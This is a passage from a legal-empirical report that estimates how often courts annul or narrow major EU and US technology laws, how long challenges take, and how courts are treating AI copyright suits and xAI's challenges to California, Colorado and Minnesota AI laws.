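| US sex-trafficking exception to Section 230 | 2018 | Narrowed | *Woodhull*, 2023 |

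Courts struck down three of the 24 laws, narrowed four and upheld eight. Two more have survived so far, and seven are untested. No law on the list is temporarily blocked, though injunctions kept the Child Online Protection Act from ever taking effect. The remaining outcome, a court-made rule, occurs only where there is no statute.

Choosing "major" laws takes some judgment. Another researcher might add the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American statute on access to data stored abroad, or drop the Geo-blocking Regulation. The list also leaves out minor statutes, which few people sue over, so it probably understates how many laws are never tested in court.

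The "narrowed" code is the most open to dispute. The Database Directive, which gave a special right to anyone who invested substantially in a database, is a fairly clear case. The organisers of British horse racing used the right to demand payment from a bookmaker for lists of runners. They lost because the Court of Justice held that the right protects investment in gathering existing data, not in creating new data. The American sex-trafficking law is harder to classify. It made it a crime to run a website with intent to "promote or facilitate" prostitution, and a federal appeals court upheld it only by reading those words to mean aiding and abetting.

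The E-Commerce Directive counts as narrowed because *Russmedia* reduced the protection that the directive gives hosts. In *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg*, FitzGerald (2026) argues that a later ruling, on driving-app data and online pornography, "quietly guts" that protection. In *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability*, published in July, Schmon (2026) warned of collateral damage to freedom of expression.

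### European laws that survived

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, dates from 27 April 2016 and has applied since 25 May 2018. It allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, and companies have contested many fines. Yet the Court of Justice has never annulled any part of the regulation. One likely reason is that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees data protection, so it is awkward to use the Charter against a law that carries out that guarantee.

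Litigants have instead argued about what the GDPR means, and several rulings have extended its reach. In December 2023, for example, the Court held that if a lender relies heavily on a credit score, the score can itself be an automated decision, which the GDPR restricts. The Court came closest to narrowing that reach in September 2025, in a case on the parallel law for EU institutions. It held that data with names replaced by codes might not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone.

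Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive looked more vulnerable. It makes video and social platforms liable for copyrighted material their users upload, unless they have tried to get a licence, made their best efforts to keep out works that rightholders have identified, and acted quickly on notices about other works. In May 2019, Poland asked the Court to annul the duty to keep works out. It argued that platforms could meet this duty only by using automatic filters, which would block lawful speech.

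In *Poland v Parliament and Council*, on 26 April 2022, the Court accepted much of that argument. It agreed that large platforms had no practical alternative to filters and that checking uploads in advance limits freedom of expression. But it upheld Article 17 because of the safeguards in its text. Lawful uploads, such as quotations and parodies, must stay available, platforms have no general duty to monitor, and users can complain about a removal. The Court added that a filter which cannot adequately tell lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. The Data Retention Directive had failed largely because it lacked comparable limits. Legislators may have written the safeguards in Article 17 with the judges in mind, or in response to the many people who had protested against the copyright directive.

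The Digital Markets Act puts competition duties on "gatekeepers". The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes certain thresholds for size and number of users. To rebut this, the company must produce arguments that "manifestly call into question" the presumption. Bytedance, TikTok's owner, sued in November 2023. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024), the General Court expedited the case and dismissed it on 17 July 2024.

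Bytedance argued that TikTok was a challenger to Meta and Google and so lacked the entrenched position required of a gatekeeper. The General Court agreed that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018 but found that it had since consolidated its position, even though both rivals had launched competing short-video services, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Bytedance's action dismissed by the CJEU*.

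Bytedance appealed, and on 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi proposed dismissing the appeal. His opinion covers only the parts that the Court asked him about. He would require a company's arguments to rebut the presumption with a "high degree of plausibility". The competition scholar Schrepel (2026) objects, in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, that this standard has no basis in competition law. He searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase in only one, the ruling under appeal. If the Court follows Biondi, it will accept a new kind of regulation largely on the legislature's terms.

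Other challenges under the Digital Markets Act have mostly failed. The General Court dismissed Apple's actions in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act*. In September it rejected the browser maker Opera's attempt to have Microsoft's Edge regulated too, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*. Meta partly succeeded in June, when the General Court annulled the designation of Facebook Marketplace but kept the one for Messenger. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026) explains that the Commission had ignored changes Meta made to Marketplace weeks before the designation, and had given inadequate reasons. The annulment had little practical effect because the Commission had dropped Marketplace a year earlier, according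 to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission*.

### The Digital Services Act

Companies have won some cases under the Digital Services Act without weakening it, so a count of rulings could mislead. The law puts extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU and makes them pay for their own supervision. On 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions that set the 2023 fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission had put its method for counting users into those decisions when it should have adopted the method in a separate legal act. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), the General Court found no error in the duty to pay. It kept the decisions in effect while the Commission redid them, for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, so the companies still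 had to pay.

One week before the fee rulings, the same court upheld the designation of Zalando, a German online fashion shop. Zalando argued that only about 30 million people a month saw offers from outside sellers, the part of its business that the act covers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025), the Commission was entitled to count all 83 million customers because Zalando could not tell which of them had seen those offers. The judges also rejected arguments that the act's designation rules were unclear, unequal and disproportionate.

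Amazon challenged the act itself more broadly, arguing that the special duties breached its freedom to conduct a business, its property rights, equality before the law, freedom of expression and the protection of confidential information. On 19 November 2025 the General Court rejected every argument. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025), the judges accepted that the duties interfere with Amazon's business and may be expensive. But they held that the legislature had "a broad discretion" and had made no manifest error in thinking that very large marketplaces could pose risks to society.

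The Court of Justice had given the legislature much less room over data retention, probably because that law exposed nearly everyone's private lives. The Digital Services Act imposes costs and disclosure requirements on a few large companies, and European courts review such burdens much less strictly.

These results are not final. In *Digital Services Act*, Peers (2026) lists pending appeals by Zalando and Amazon, a cross-appeal by the Commission in Amazon's case, and pending challenges by three pornography sites. The General Court rejected a challenge by a fourth site, Stripchat, in October 2026. Elon Musk's platform X is contesting a €120 million fine under the EU's transparency rules, and the US government has said it will join the case on his side (Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

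### American laws that survived

The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 requires public libraries that accept federal internet subsidies to install filters that block obscene images and, for minors, other harmful ones. A three-judge court struck it down, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3 on 23 June 2003. Congress had much the same aim as in the indecency provisions the Court struck down in *Reno*, but this time it attached a condition to federal money instead of creating a crime. Librarians could also switch off the filter for an adult who asked.

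The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans tools that break copy protection. The hacker magazine *2600* published a program that unlocked DVDs and argued that computer code is speech. A federal appeals court agreed in 2001 that code can be speech, but upheld the ban because it targeted what the code did rather than any idea it expressed.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act has never faced a serious constitutional challenge, although it covers most commercial websites aimed at children under 13. Google and YouTube agreed in 2019 to pay $170 million over alleged violations of the act rather than fight in court. Section 230 has attracted many disputes over its meaning, but none that seriously threatened its validity. Some laws, such as the E-Sign Act, which made electronic signatures legally valid, have few natural opponents.

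Courts struck down two of the American statutes in the table. Congress passed both before the end of 1998 to protect children, and both restricted what adults could read or publish. Courts have not struck down any of the later American laws in the table.

### From counts to a probability

For a court to annul a law, somebody must challenge its validity, a court must reach a final decision on the merits, and the challenger must win. Estimating the probability of each step separately shows at which step most laws avoid being annulled.

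With so few laws, the raw shares are unreliable. A simple Bayesian correction is (k+1)/(n+2), where n is the number of laws and k is the number with a given outcome. It initially treats every possible rate as equally likely, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If courts had annulled none of five laws, for example, the estimate would be one in seven instead of zero.

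| Step | Count | Raw share | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone challenges the law's validity | 14 of 24 | 58% | 58% |
| A court finally decides, if challenged | 12 of 14 | 86% | 81% |
| The court annuls the law, if it decides | 3 of 12 | 25% | 29% |

Multiplying the raw shares gives 3/24, or 12.5 percent. Multiplying the Bayesian estimates gives about 13 percent, and applying the formula once to the whole list gives (3+1)/(24+2), or 15 percent. The last figure is the simplest to use. Under the same assumptions, the true rate has a 95 percent probability of lying between about 5 and 31 percent.

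The figure for the middle step is probably too high, because suits abandoned years ago are hard to find and the count may well have missed some. The two undecided challenges, to the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, are still on appeal.

Narrowing cannot be split into the same steps, because litigants argue about the meaning of almost every important law. But narrowed laws can be counted together with annulled ones. Courts then changed seven of the 24 laws, and the estimate doubles to (7+1)/26, or 31 percent, with a range of about 15 to 49 percent. One reason to include narrowed laws is that American judges often enforce constitutional limits by narrowing a statute without calling it unconstitutional (Whittington 2021, *The Supreme Court as a Symbol in the Culture War*).

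Recoding the doubtful cases also changes the result. The figure falls from 31 percent to 23 percent if the American sex-trafficking law and the E-Commerce Directive count as unchanged, and rises to 35 percent if *Zeran* counts as a court rewriting Section 230.

The choice of which borderline laws to include affects the estimates less. Adding three laws that fall just outside the rule would make them 17 percent for annulment and 34 percent for any change. The first is a 1996 American ban on computer-generated child sexual abuse images, which the Supreme Court partly struck down in 2002. The second is the EU's 2016 directive on airline passenger data, which the Court of Justice upheld in 2022 only by reading it very narrowly. The third is the American law against TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025.

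The formula understates the uncertainty because it treats the laws as independent, which they are not. Congress wrote the Child Online Protection Act to replace the provisions it lost in *Reno*, and the Court of Justice relied on its data retention ruling when it narrowed the ePrivacy Directive.

### How other laws fare

Courts do not seem to strike down technology laws much more often than other legislation. Garot counted every preliminary ruling between 1987 and 2023 in which a national court had questioned the validity of an EU act. The Court of Justice examined the validity of legislative acts in 231 cases and found a defect in 32, or 14 percent. At that rate, we would expect one or two annulments in twelve validity decisions. The table contains three, but the difference could easily be chance with so few decisions.

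However, the two sets match only loosely. About three quarters of the requests about legislative acts concerned laws that the Council had passed alone, and farming and fisheries were by far the most common subject. Only nine of the 518 requests in Garot's study dealt with data protection.

Whittington's *Judicial Review of Congress Dataset Description of Variables* (2022) describes a catalogue of 1,308 cases up to the term that began in October 2017. It includes every case in which the US Supreme Court examined whether a federal law, or one use of it, was constitutional. The American Interest's *Repugnant Laws* (2020) quotes his finding that the Court was more likely to uphold a law than to strike it down, even in periods when it struck down unusually many. Earlier lists left out cases in which the Court upheld laws and also undercounted those in which it struck them down.

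Whittington thinks politics explains much of this pattern. Presidents and senators choose the justices, and they seldom choose people who deeply oppose their programmes. Courts also keep their power partly because they don't use it against elected politicians too often.

Both data sets cover only laws that reached a high court, so they probably overstate the risk to an ordinary law. A lower court in the EU may reject a weak challenge on its own, but it must ask the Court of Justice before treating an EU law as invalid. The weakest challenges therefore never reach the Court of Justice. Similarly, the few cases the US Supreme Court accepts tend to be difficult.

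### Where AI rules belong

Executive decisions need a separate reference class. In Garot's data, the Court of Justice found a defect in 73 of 205 cases (36 percent) involving acts below the level of legislation, most of them the Commission's. That is about two and a half times the rate for legislation. Officials can exceed the powers a statute gives them, and this was the most common ground of review in her study. The rate is similar in the recent platform cases. Of the nine General Court judgments described above on decisions under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, three annulled at least part of a decision. But the Commission can often repair an annulled decision, as it may do with the fees, so annulling a decision usually changes less than annulling a statute.

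American state laws don't fit the table either. They can fail in court for reasons that don't apply to federal statutes, such as conflict with federal law. The child-safety laws compared earlier are a poor guide to the average state law, because NetChoice chose which ones to challenge. Whittington also leaves state laws out of his data.

The EU's AI Act belongs in the class because the Parliament and the Council passed it together, and a future AI statute from the US Congress would belong there too. For either law, a reasonable starting estimate is a 15 percent chance that courts eventually annul a main provision and a 31 percent chance that they annul or narrow one. Only one of the seven changes in the table, *Reno*, came within five years of adoption, so the same formula gives about an 8 percent chance that courts annul or narrow a main provision in that period.

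A forecast for a particular rule should adjust these figures for the rule's content. Duties on large developers to assess risks and publish information resemble those in the Digital Services Act, which European judges have so far upheld. Peers reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026, so the act also covers one leading AI product directly. A law that made AI companies store everyone's conversations for the police would be much more like the Data Retention Directive, and its chances in court would be far worse than the average suggests.

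## How long does it take to get from a new law to a settled answer?

Knowing that there is a 15 percent chance that courts will eventually annul a law is of limited use to a developer who must decide what to build next year, because the developer also needs to know how long a settled answer will take. That time has three parts: from the law's adoption to the first challenge, from that challenge to a final ruling, and, if the law is annulled, from the ruling to a replacement.

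### Which wait is longest

Organised opponents usually sue quickly. Of the 24 technology laws counted earlier, 14 faced a challenge to their validity. In ten of those disputes the challenger sued a public authority, and in the other four a defendant accused of violating the law argued that it was invalid. If we add the suit over the 2024 American law on the sale of TikTok, opponents filed six of the eleven suits against public authorities within three months of the law's adoption. The slowest challenger, the Danish film retailer in *Laserdisken*, took 20 months.

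For these eleven laws, the wait from challenge to final ruling is typically about three and a half years, much longer than the wait from new law to challenge. Safe Harbor reversed that pattern, because nobody complained about it for almost thirteen years.

The wait for a replacement varies most. It was nine months for Safe Harbor and has reached 152 months for the Data Retention Directive, which still has no replacement. The European Commission could replace Safe Harbor without a legislative vote, but a new retention law needs one.

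For most challenged laws, then, the court case is the longest stage. If a court annuls a statute, replacing it can take even longer, and the legislature may never pass a new one.

### How long each court takes

The figures below on how long cases take come from the courts themselves. The European figures are averages for 2025, from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026) and, for competition cases, its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The American figures are medians for the year ending June 2026, from the U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary* (2026) and *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026).

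| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Preliminary ruling by the Court of Justice | 16.9 |
| General Court, all cases | 16.0 |
| General Court, judgments in competition cases | 32.5 |
| Appeal from the General Court to the Court of Justice | 15.1 |
| American district court, filing to the end of a civil case | 6.9 |
| American district court, filing to a civil trial | 33.7 |
| Appeal in the Second Circuit (New York) | 15.9 |
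| Appeal in the Ninth Circuit (California) | 11.5 |
| Appeal in the D.C. Circuit | 10.9 |

The figure for preliminary rulings covers only the time after a national court sends its question to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Digital Rights Ireland spent seven and a half years on its suit, and nearly six of them passed before the Irish High Court sent its question.

The European average for appeals includes many easy cases. Gaudissart reports in *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice* that the Court closed 35 percent of its appeals in 2025 by orders under simplified rules, for instance because an appeal was clearly unfounded. Bytedance's appeal under the Digital Markets Act has already lasted more than two years. Only 24 of the 156 appeals that ended in 2025 succeeded, and in 19 of those the Court sent the case back to the General Court for another round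 of proceedings.

In the United States, the appeals court's ruling is usually the last. The Supreme Court decided only 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026). When the Court does accept a petition, it does so an average of 135 days after docketing, according to SCOTUSgate, an unofficial dashboard. The justices then need time for briefs and a hearing. SCOTUSblog reports that the time from hearing to decision averaged 85 to 90 days in the early 2000s and reached a recent peak of 122 days in the 2022–23 term. Supreme Court review therefore often adds about a year.

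### Why a simple average misleads

Statistics on court speed generally cover only cases that have ended. A dispute that is still open after, say, 40 months is "right-censored", meaning that we know its minimum length but not its total length. Leaving such disputes out makes courts look faster than they are, because shorter cases are more likely to have ended by the time the data are collected.

The American district courts are an unusually clear example. In June 2024, nearly 42 percent of their pending civil cases were more than three years old, but the median duration of cases they had closed in the previous year was 8.1 months. Over the next twelve months they closed a very large number of old cases, and the median rose to 22.5 months. A year later it was down to 6.9 months. The median changed because the old cases counted only once they closed, not because judges slowed down and then sped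 up.

An average based on finished cases would also leave out most of Europe's platform cases. Companies and others brought 21 cases on digital markets and services before the General Court from 2023 to 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The General Court had finished five of them by the end of 2025.

A standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It includes an unfinished dispute for as long as we have observed it, then drops it without treating it as settled. The table shows the estimate for the eleven suits, measured in completed months up to 5 December 2026.

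| Law | First challenge | Final ruling | Months | Estimated share still unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US TikTok law | May 2024 | January 2025 | 8 | 91% |
| US indecency provisions | February 1996 | June 1997 | 16 | 82% |
| US Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act | June 2007 | September 2009 | 26 | 73% |
| US Children's Internet Protection Act | March 2001 | June 2003 | 27 | 64% |
| EU Copyright Directive of 2019 | May 2019 | April 2022 | 35 | 55% |
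| EU Digital Markets Act | November 2023 | Pending | 36 so far | 55% |
| EU Digital Services Act | July 2023 | Pending | 41 so far | 55% |
| EU Copyright Directive of 2001 | February 2003 | September 2006 | 42 | 41% |
| US sex-trafficking exception to Section 230 | June 2018 | July 2023 | 60 | 27% |
| EU Data Retention Directive | July 2006 | April 2014 | 93 | 14% |
| US Child Online Protection Act | October 1998 | January 2009 | 122 | 0% |

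The TikTok case ends after 8 months, leaving ten of the eleven disputes, or 91 percent, unsettled. Four more rulings lower the unsettled share to six of eleven, or 55 percent, by month 35. The two pending disputes drop out of the calculation at 36 and 41 months, which doesn't change the share but leaves only four disputes under observation. One of those ends in month 42, which lowers the share to three quarters of 55 percent, or 41 percent.

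The median wait is the point at which the share first drops to half or below, here 42 months. The median for the nine finished disputes alone is 35. The average rises as well, from 48 months for the finished disputes to 53 with the correction. (The corrected average is the sum, over every month, of the share still unsettled.)

On these figures, a dispute over a technology law has a 45 percent chance of ending within three years and a 73 percent chance of ending within five. These estimates are rough because they come from only eleven disputes. The 95 percent range for the three-year estimate runs from about 16 to 75 percent.

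The method also assumes that a pending dispute will last about as long as others that reached the same age. That is doubtful for these two, because the General Court has already ruled in both and an Advocate General has given his opinion in Bytedance's appeal. If both appeals end in the first half of 2027, the average for all eleven will be about 47 months, and the correction will have been too large.

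### TikTok in eight months

President Biden signed the TikTok law on 24 April 2024. It barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese parent, Bytedance, sold the American business. TikTok and Bytedance sued on 7 May. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law on 6 December, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously on 17 January, two days before the deadline.

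Congress made much of this speed possible. The law sent every challenge straight to the D.C. Circuit, skipping the trial court, the slowest stage of ordinary litigation. The deadline also sped up the case. Both sides wanted a decision before it, so they jointly asked the appeals court to rule by 6 December. The Supreme Court then took two days to accept the case and seven to decide it after the hearing. It also helped that the main question, whether the law violated free speech, was a legal one that the judges could answer from written evidence, without years of exchanging documents.

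The justices held that the law targeted a foreign adversary's control of the app and its access to Americans' data, rather than what anyone said on it. They stressed that their ruling was narrow, partly because they had so little time to consider the case. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was less certain than he would have liked.

The legal question was settled, but on 20 January President Trump ordered officials not to enforce the law, and he extended that order several times. A new joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took over the American business in January 2026, a year after the deadline.

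Congress prescribed a three-judge panel and a direct appeal for challenges to both the indecency provisions and the library-filter law, and those disputes took 16 and 27 months respectively. It gave the Child Online Protection Act no such fast route. That law also concerned what children could see online, and the same organisation that had challenged the indecency provisions sued over it. The case reached the Supreme Court twice, went back for a trial and took more than ten years. The indecency provisions and the Child Online Protection Act were not identical, but the comparison suggests that a legislature can do a lot to get a quick answer if it wants one.

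EU litigants depend more on the judges for speed. The Court of Justice used a fast procedure in seven of the 88 cases in which one was proposed in 2025, according to Gaudissart.

### Intel and Google Shopping

The slowest disputes in European technology law concern competition fines. They test how the Commission applied an old treaty rule, not whether a new law is valid, but they are a good guide to how long a rich company can contest a large penalty.

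In May 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for using rebates and payments to keep computer makers and a retailer away from a rival's chips. The General Court upheld the fine in 2014. In 2017 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside because the General Court had not properly examined Intel's economic arguments. The General Court reconsidered the case and annulled the fine in 2022. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in October 2024, more than fifteen years after the Commission's decision.

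The case continued because part of the original finding had survived, concerning Intel's payments to computer makers to delay or cancel products with its rival's chips. The Commission imposed a new fine for those payments in 2023. The General Court cut that fine from €376 million to €237 million in December 2025, as American Legal Blogger reports, eighteen years after Intel's conduct had ended.

*Google Shopping* followed a simpler course. In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own price-comparison service above its competitors' in search results. The General Court upheld the fine in 2021, and the Court of Justice upheld it in September 2024, more than seven years after the Commission's decision and nearly fifteen after the first formal complaint.

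Google had to comply long before then. The Commission gave it 90 days to change its search results, and it did so in September 2017, although competitors complained that the changes were inadequate. The EU legislature also settled the rule for future conduct before the Court of Justice ruled. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 forbids gatekeepers to favour their own services in rankings, so the Commission no longer has to prove harm to competition in each case.

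### Does delay decide the case?

Wilf-Townsend's argument that delay favours AI companies rests mainly on copyright suits. The main question in copyright is whether training a model on protected works is "fair use", a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. He thinks a judge could write a plausible opinion either way, so the money that companies invest in the meantime can influence the decision. He compares the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026 with the annual output of a country whose economy is between Sweden's and Argentina's in size. He expects the Supreme Court to avoid the question for as long as it can.

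His main example, the New York Times' suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, had some 1,300 docket entries when he counted them. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September when the company asked for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), is entry 1,496. The Times and Microsoft set out their own positions at the same time (Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026)).

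Reaching that stage took 32 months. In March 2025 the judge let the main claims go ahead, though OPB's *Judge allows New York Times copyright case against OpenAI to go forward* (2025) noted that he had not set a trial date. A long fight over evidence followed, in which a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to hand over 88 million logs of its models' output (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). The same month, the parties had the last round of written arguments postponed from 16 October to 6 November. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026) remarked that the pool of cases that might produce a fair-use decision in 2026 was "dwindling fast". *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that in early November the publishers,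 who by then asserted rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling.

Yet the case is not slow for its district. It is now 35 months old, and the median civil case that goes to trial there takes 38.4 months to reach it, according to the U.S. Courts. This supports Wilf-Townsend's complaint that courts are handling AI at the pace of ordinary litigation. If the judge rules by mid-2027 and the Second Circuit takes its median time, an appeal would end in late 2028. Supreme Court review could push the final answer into 2029 or 2030.

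Copyright suits against AI companies are accumulating faster than courts can resolve them. beSpacific's *Mark Zuckerberg sued for copyright infringement by Elsevier, book publishers* (2026) reports 105 suits as of 5 May. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026) lists 128 as of 19 July, an increase of about two a week. The total overstates the number of separate disputes because the site counts every suit, even if a court later merges it with others.

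*Bartz v. Anthropic* is harder to fit into the argument. Authors sued in August 2024 over books that Anthropic used to train its Claude models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. He certified a class of copyright owners in July, and by late August Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books. The Final Column's *AI Copyright Litigation Tracker* (2025) lists the last two instalments, $450 million each, as due in September 2026 and September 2027.

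As Wilf-Townsend points out, Alsup found a narrow ground for liability and left training alone. Wilf-Townsend's theory predicts this. But Alsup decided the main question ten months after the suit began, when delay had done far less to entrench the industry, so his ruling on fair use may simply reflect his view of the law. The case also supports Wilf-Townsend's suggestion that judges could move faster if they chose to.

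The best new evidence for the theory is a brief that the United States (2026) filed in the OpenAI litigation on 1 September. The government warned that a misunderstanding of fair use would end up "hindering American prosperity and economic mobility". Wilf-Townsend had described economic pressure that judges might feel without anybody mentioning it, but here the government raised it explicitly with the court.

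### Industries that lost anyway

Courts sometimes rule against established and valuable practices, so entrenchment does not reliably protect an industry. The New York Times was itself a defendant in *New York Times v. Tasini*. For years, publishers had sold freelance writers' articles to electronic databases without asking the writers. Six writers sued in 1993, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 7–2 in June 2001. The publishers had warned that losing would leave holes in the historical record, but the majority answered that speculation about future harm was no reason to shrink authors' rights.

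In *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that isolating a naturally occurring stretch of human DNA does not make it patentable. The US Patent Office had been granting such patents for about 30 years, and biotechnology companies had relied on them when investing. In Europe, more than 5,000 companies relied on Privacy Shield when the Court of Justice annulled it without a grace period.

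These examples show that relying on a practice does not guarantee a win, but the losers could all carry on fairly cheaply. Publishers could delete articles or get the writers' permission, biotechnology companies could still patent synthetic DNA, and data exporters could switch to standard contractual clauses. An AI company that had to license every text it trains on would face a much larger bill and might be unable to find all the owners.

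Other cases fit Wilf-Townsend's theory better. Film studios sued Sony over its home video recorder in 1976, when few people owned one. By the time the Supreme Court ruled for Sony in 1984, millions of American homes had one. In August 2024, nearly four years after the government sued Google, a federal judge found that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. A year later he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and wrote that the arrival of generative AI had changed the course of the case.

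The Google ruling supports a weaker and probably more accurate version of the theory, in which delay affects what a court orders more than whether it finds a violation. A judge can rule against AI training without shutting it down. The majority in *Tasini* noted that a finding of infringement does not have to lead to an injunction, and that courts and the parties could work out a system of payment.

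Such a payment could come to $8.1 billion for 10.8 million works at $750 each, the minimum under American law for each infringed work that qualifies for statutory damages. At the *Bartz* rate of $3,000, it would be about $32 billion. Both figures are probably too high, since many of the articles may not qualify and a court might count a whole newspaper issue as one work. Even the larger sum would pay for past training without banning the practice.

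A small company may close before the courts reach a settled answer. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a legal-research start-up, in May 2020 for using its material to build a competing AI tool. Ross closed in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. A judge rejected Ross's fair-use defence in February 2025, and in July 2026 ChatGPT Is Eating the World still listed the case as on appeal.

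## How are American courts treating state AI laws?

Congress has not passed a general AI law, so a company that objects to an AI rule usually has to sue a state. The most active challenger is xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the chatbot Grok. Between 29 December 2025 and 27 July 2026, xAI sued California over a disclosure law, Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems, and Minnesota over a ban on tools that make fake nude images. By early December 2026, California's law was in force, Colorado had replaced its law, and an appeals court had blocked Minnesota's. No court had issued a final ruling on whether any of the three was constitutional.

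### When a state makes a company speak

California's AB 2013 (September 2024) requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, roughly how large they are, and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law "modest on its face". xAI argued that the law "threatens to gut the AI industry", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

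xAI sued three days before the duties began on 1 January 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* lists its three objections. xAI argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, that the law is too vague, and that it compels speech in breach of the First Amendment.

The speech objection matters most for other AI laws, because nearly every transparency law makes a company publish something. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain the three tests that a judge might apply:

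- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a government dictates what somebody must say. The state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
- ***Central Hudson***, a 1980 case about an electricity company's advertising, supplies a looser test for commercial speech. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without going further than necessary.
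- ***Zauderer***, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is looser still. A state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws that get this test survive it.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction against California's AI training disclosure law on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He found that the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech, because they help customers choose between models. xAI claimed that California's real aim was to influence what models say by exposing biased data. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this, and noted that the language about bias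 came from a labour federation that had backed the bill.

He then chose *Central Hudson*, holding California to a stricter standard than *Zauderer*, the test xAI itself had proposed for commercial speech. California still prevailed. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He was also unpersuaded by the vagueness claim, because xAI objected that the law did not define "dataset" but had used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

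California could still lose. Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law demands too much. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Even if California wins again, the court may hold only that xAI has not yet shown enough to justify an injunction.

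### How Colorado's law disappeared

Colorado's SB 24-205 went well beyond disclosure. It covered "high-risk" AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Wharton's *The Colorado AI Act, xAI, and the DOJ* lists other duties, including impact assessments and, in some cases, human review of a decision. Governor Jared Polis signed the law in 2024 despite having doubts about it, and legislators later postponed its start to 30 June 2026.

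xAI sued on 9 April 2026. According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, the company argued that the law would force it to change Grok's training and answers to match Colorado's position on contested subjects. It also raised two arguments that had played no part in the California case.

One of xAI's objections to Colorado's AI law was about interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have long inferred that a state may not unduly burden that trade, even when Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports xAI's complaint that the law applied whenever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, wherever the interaction took place.

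That argument became much weaker in 2023, when the Supreme Court decided *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in other states. The justices unanimously refused to adopt a general rule against state laws with large effects outside the state. A state still may not favour its own businesses over outsiders. Courts can also strike down a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, but the pork producers lost on that test too.

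a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that some state AI proposals would fail this balancing test, because they impose large costs elsewhere and leave developers few ways to reduce them. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so it has an obvious interest in the answer. But the argument has some substance. A meat company can keep a separate supply of pork for California, at a price, whereas training a separate frontier model for each state would be absurdly expensive.

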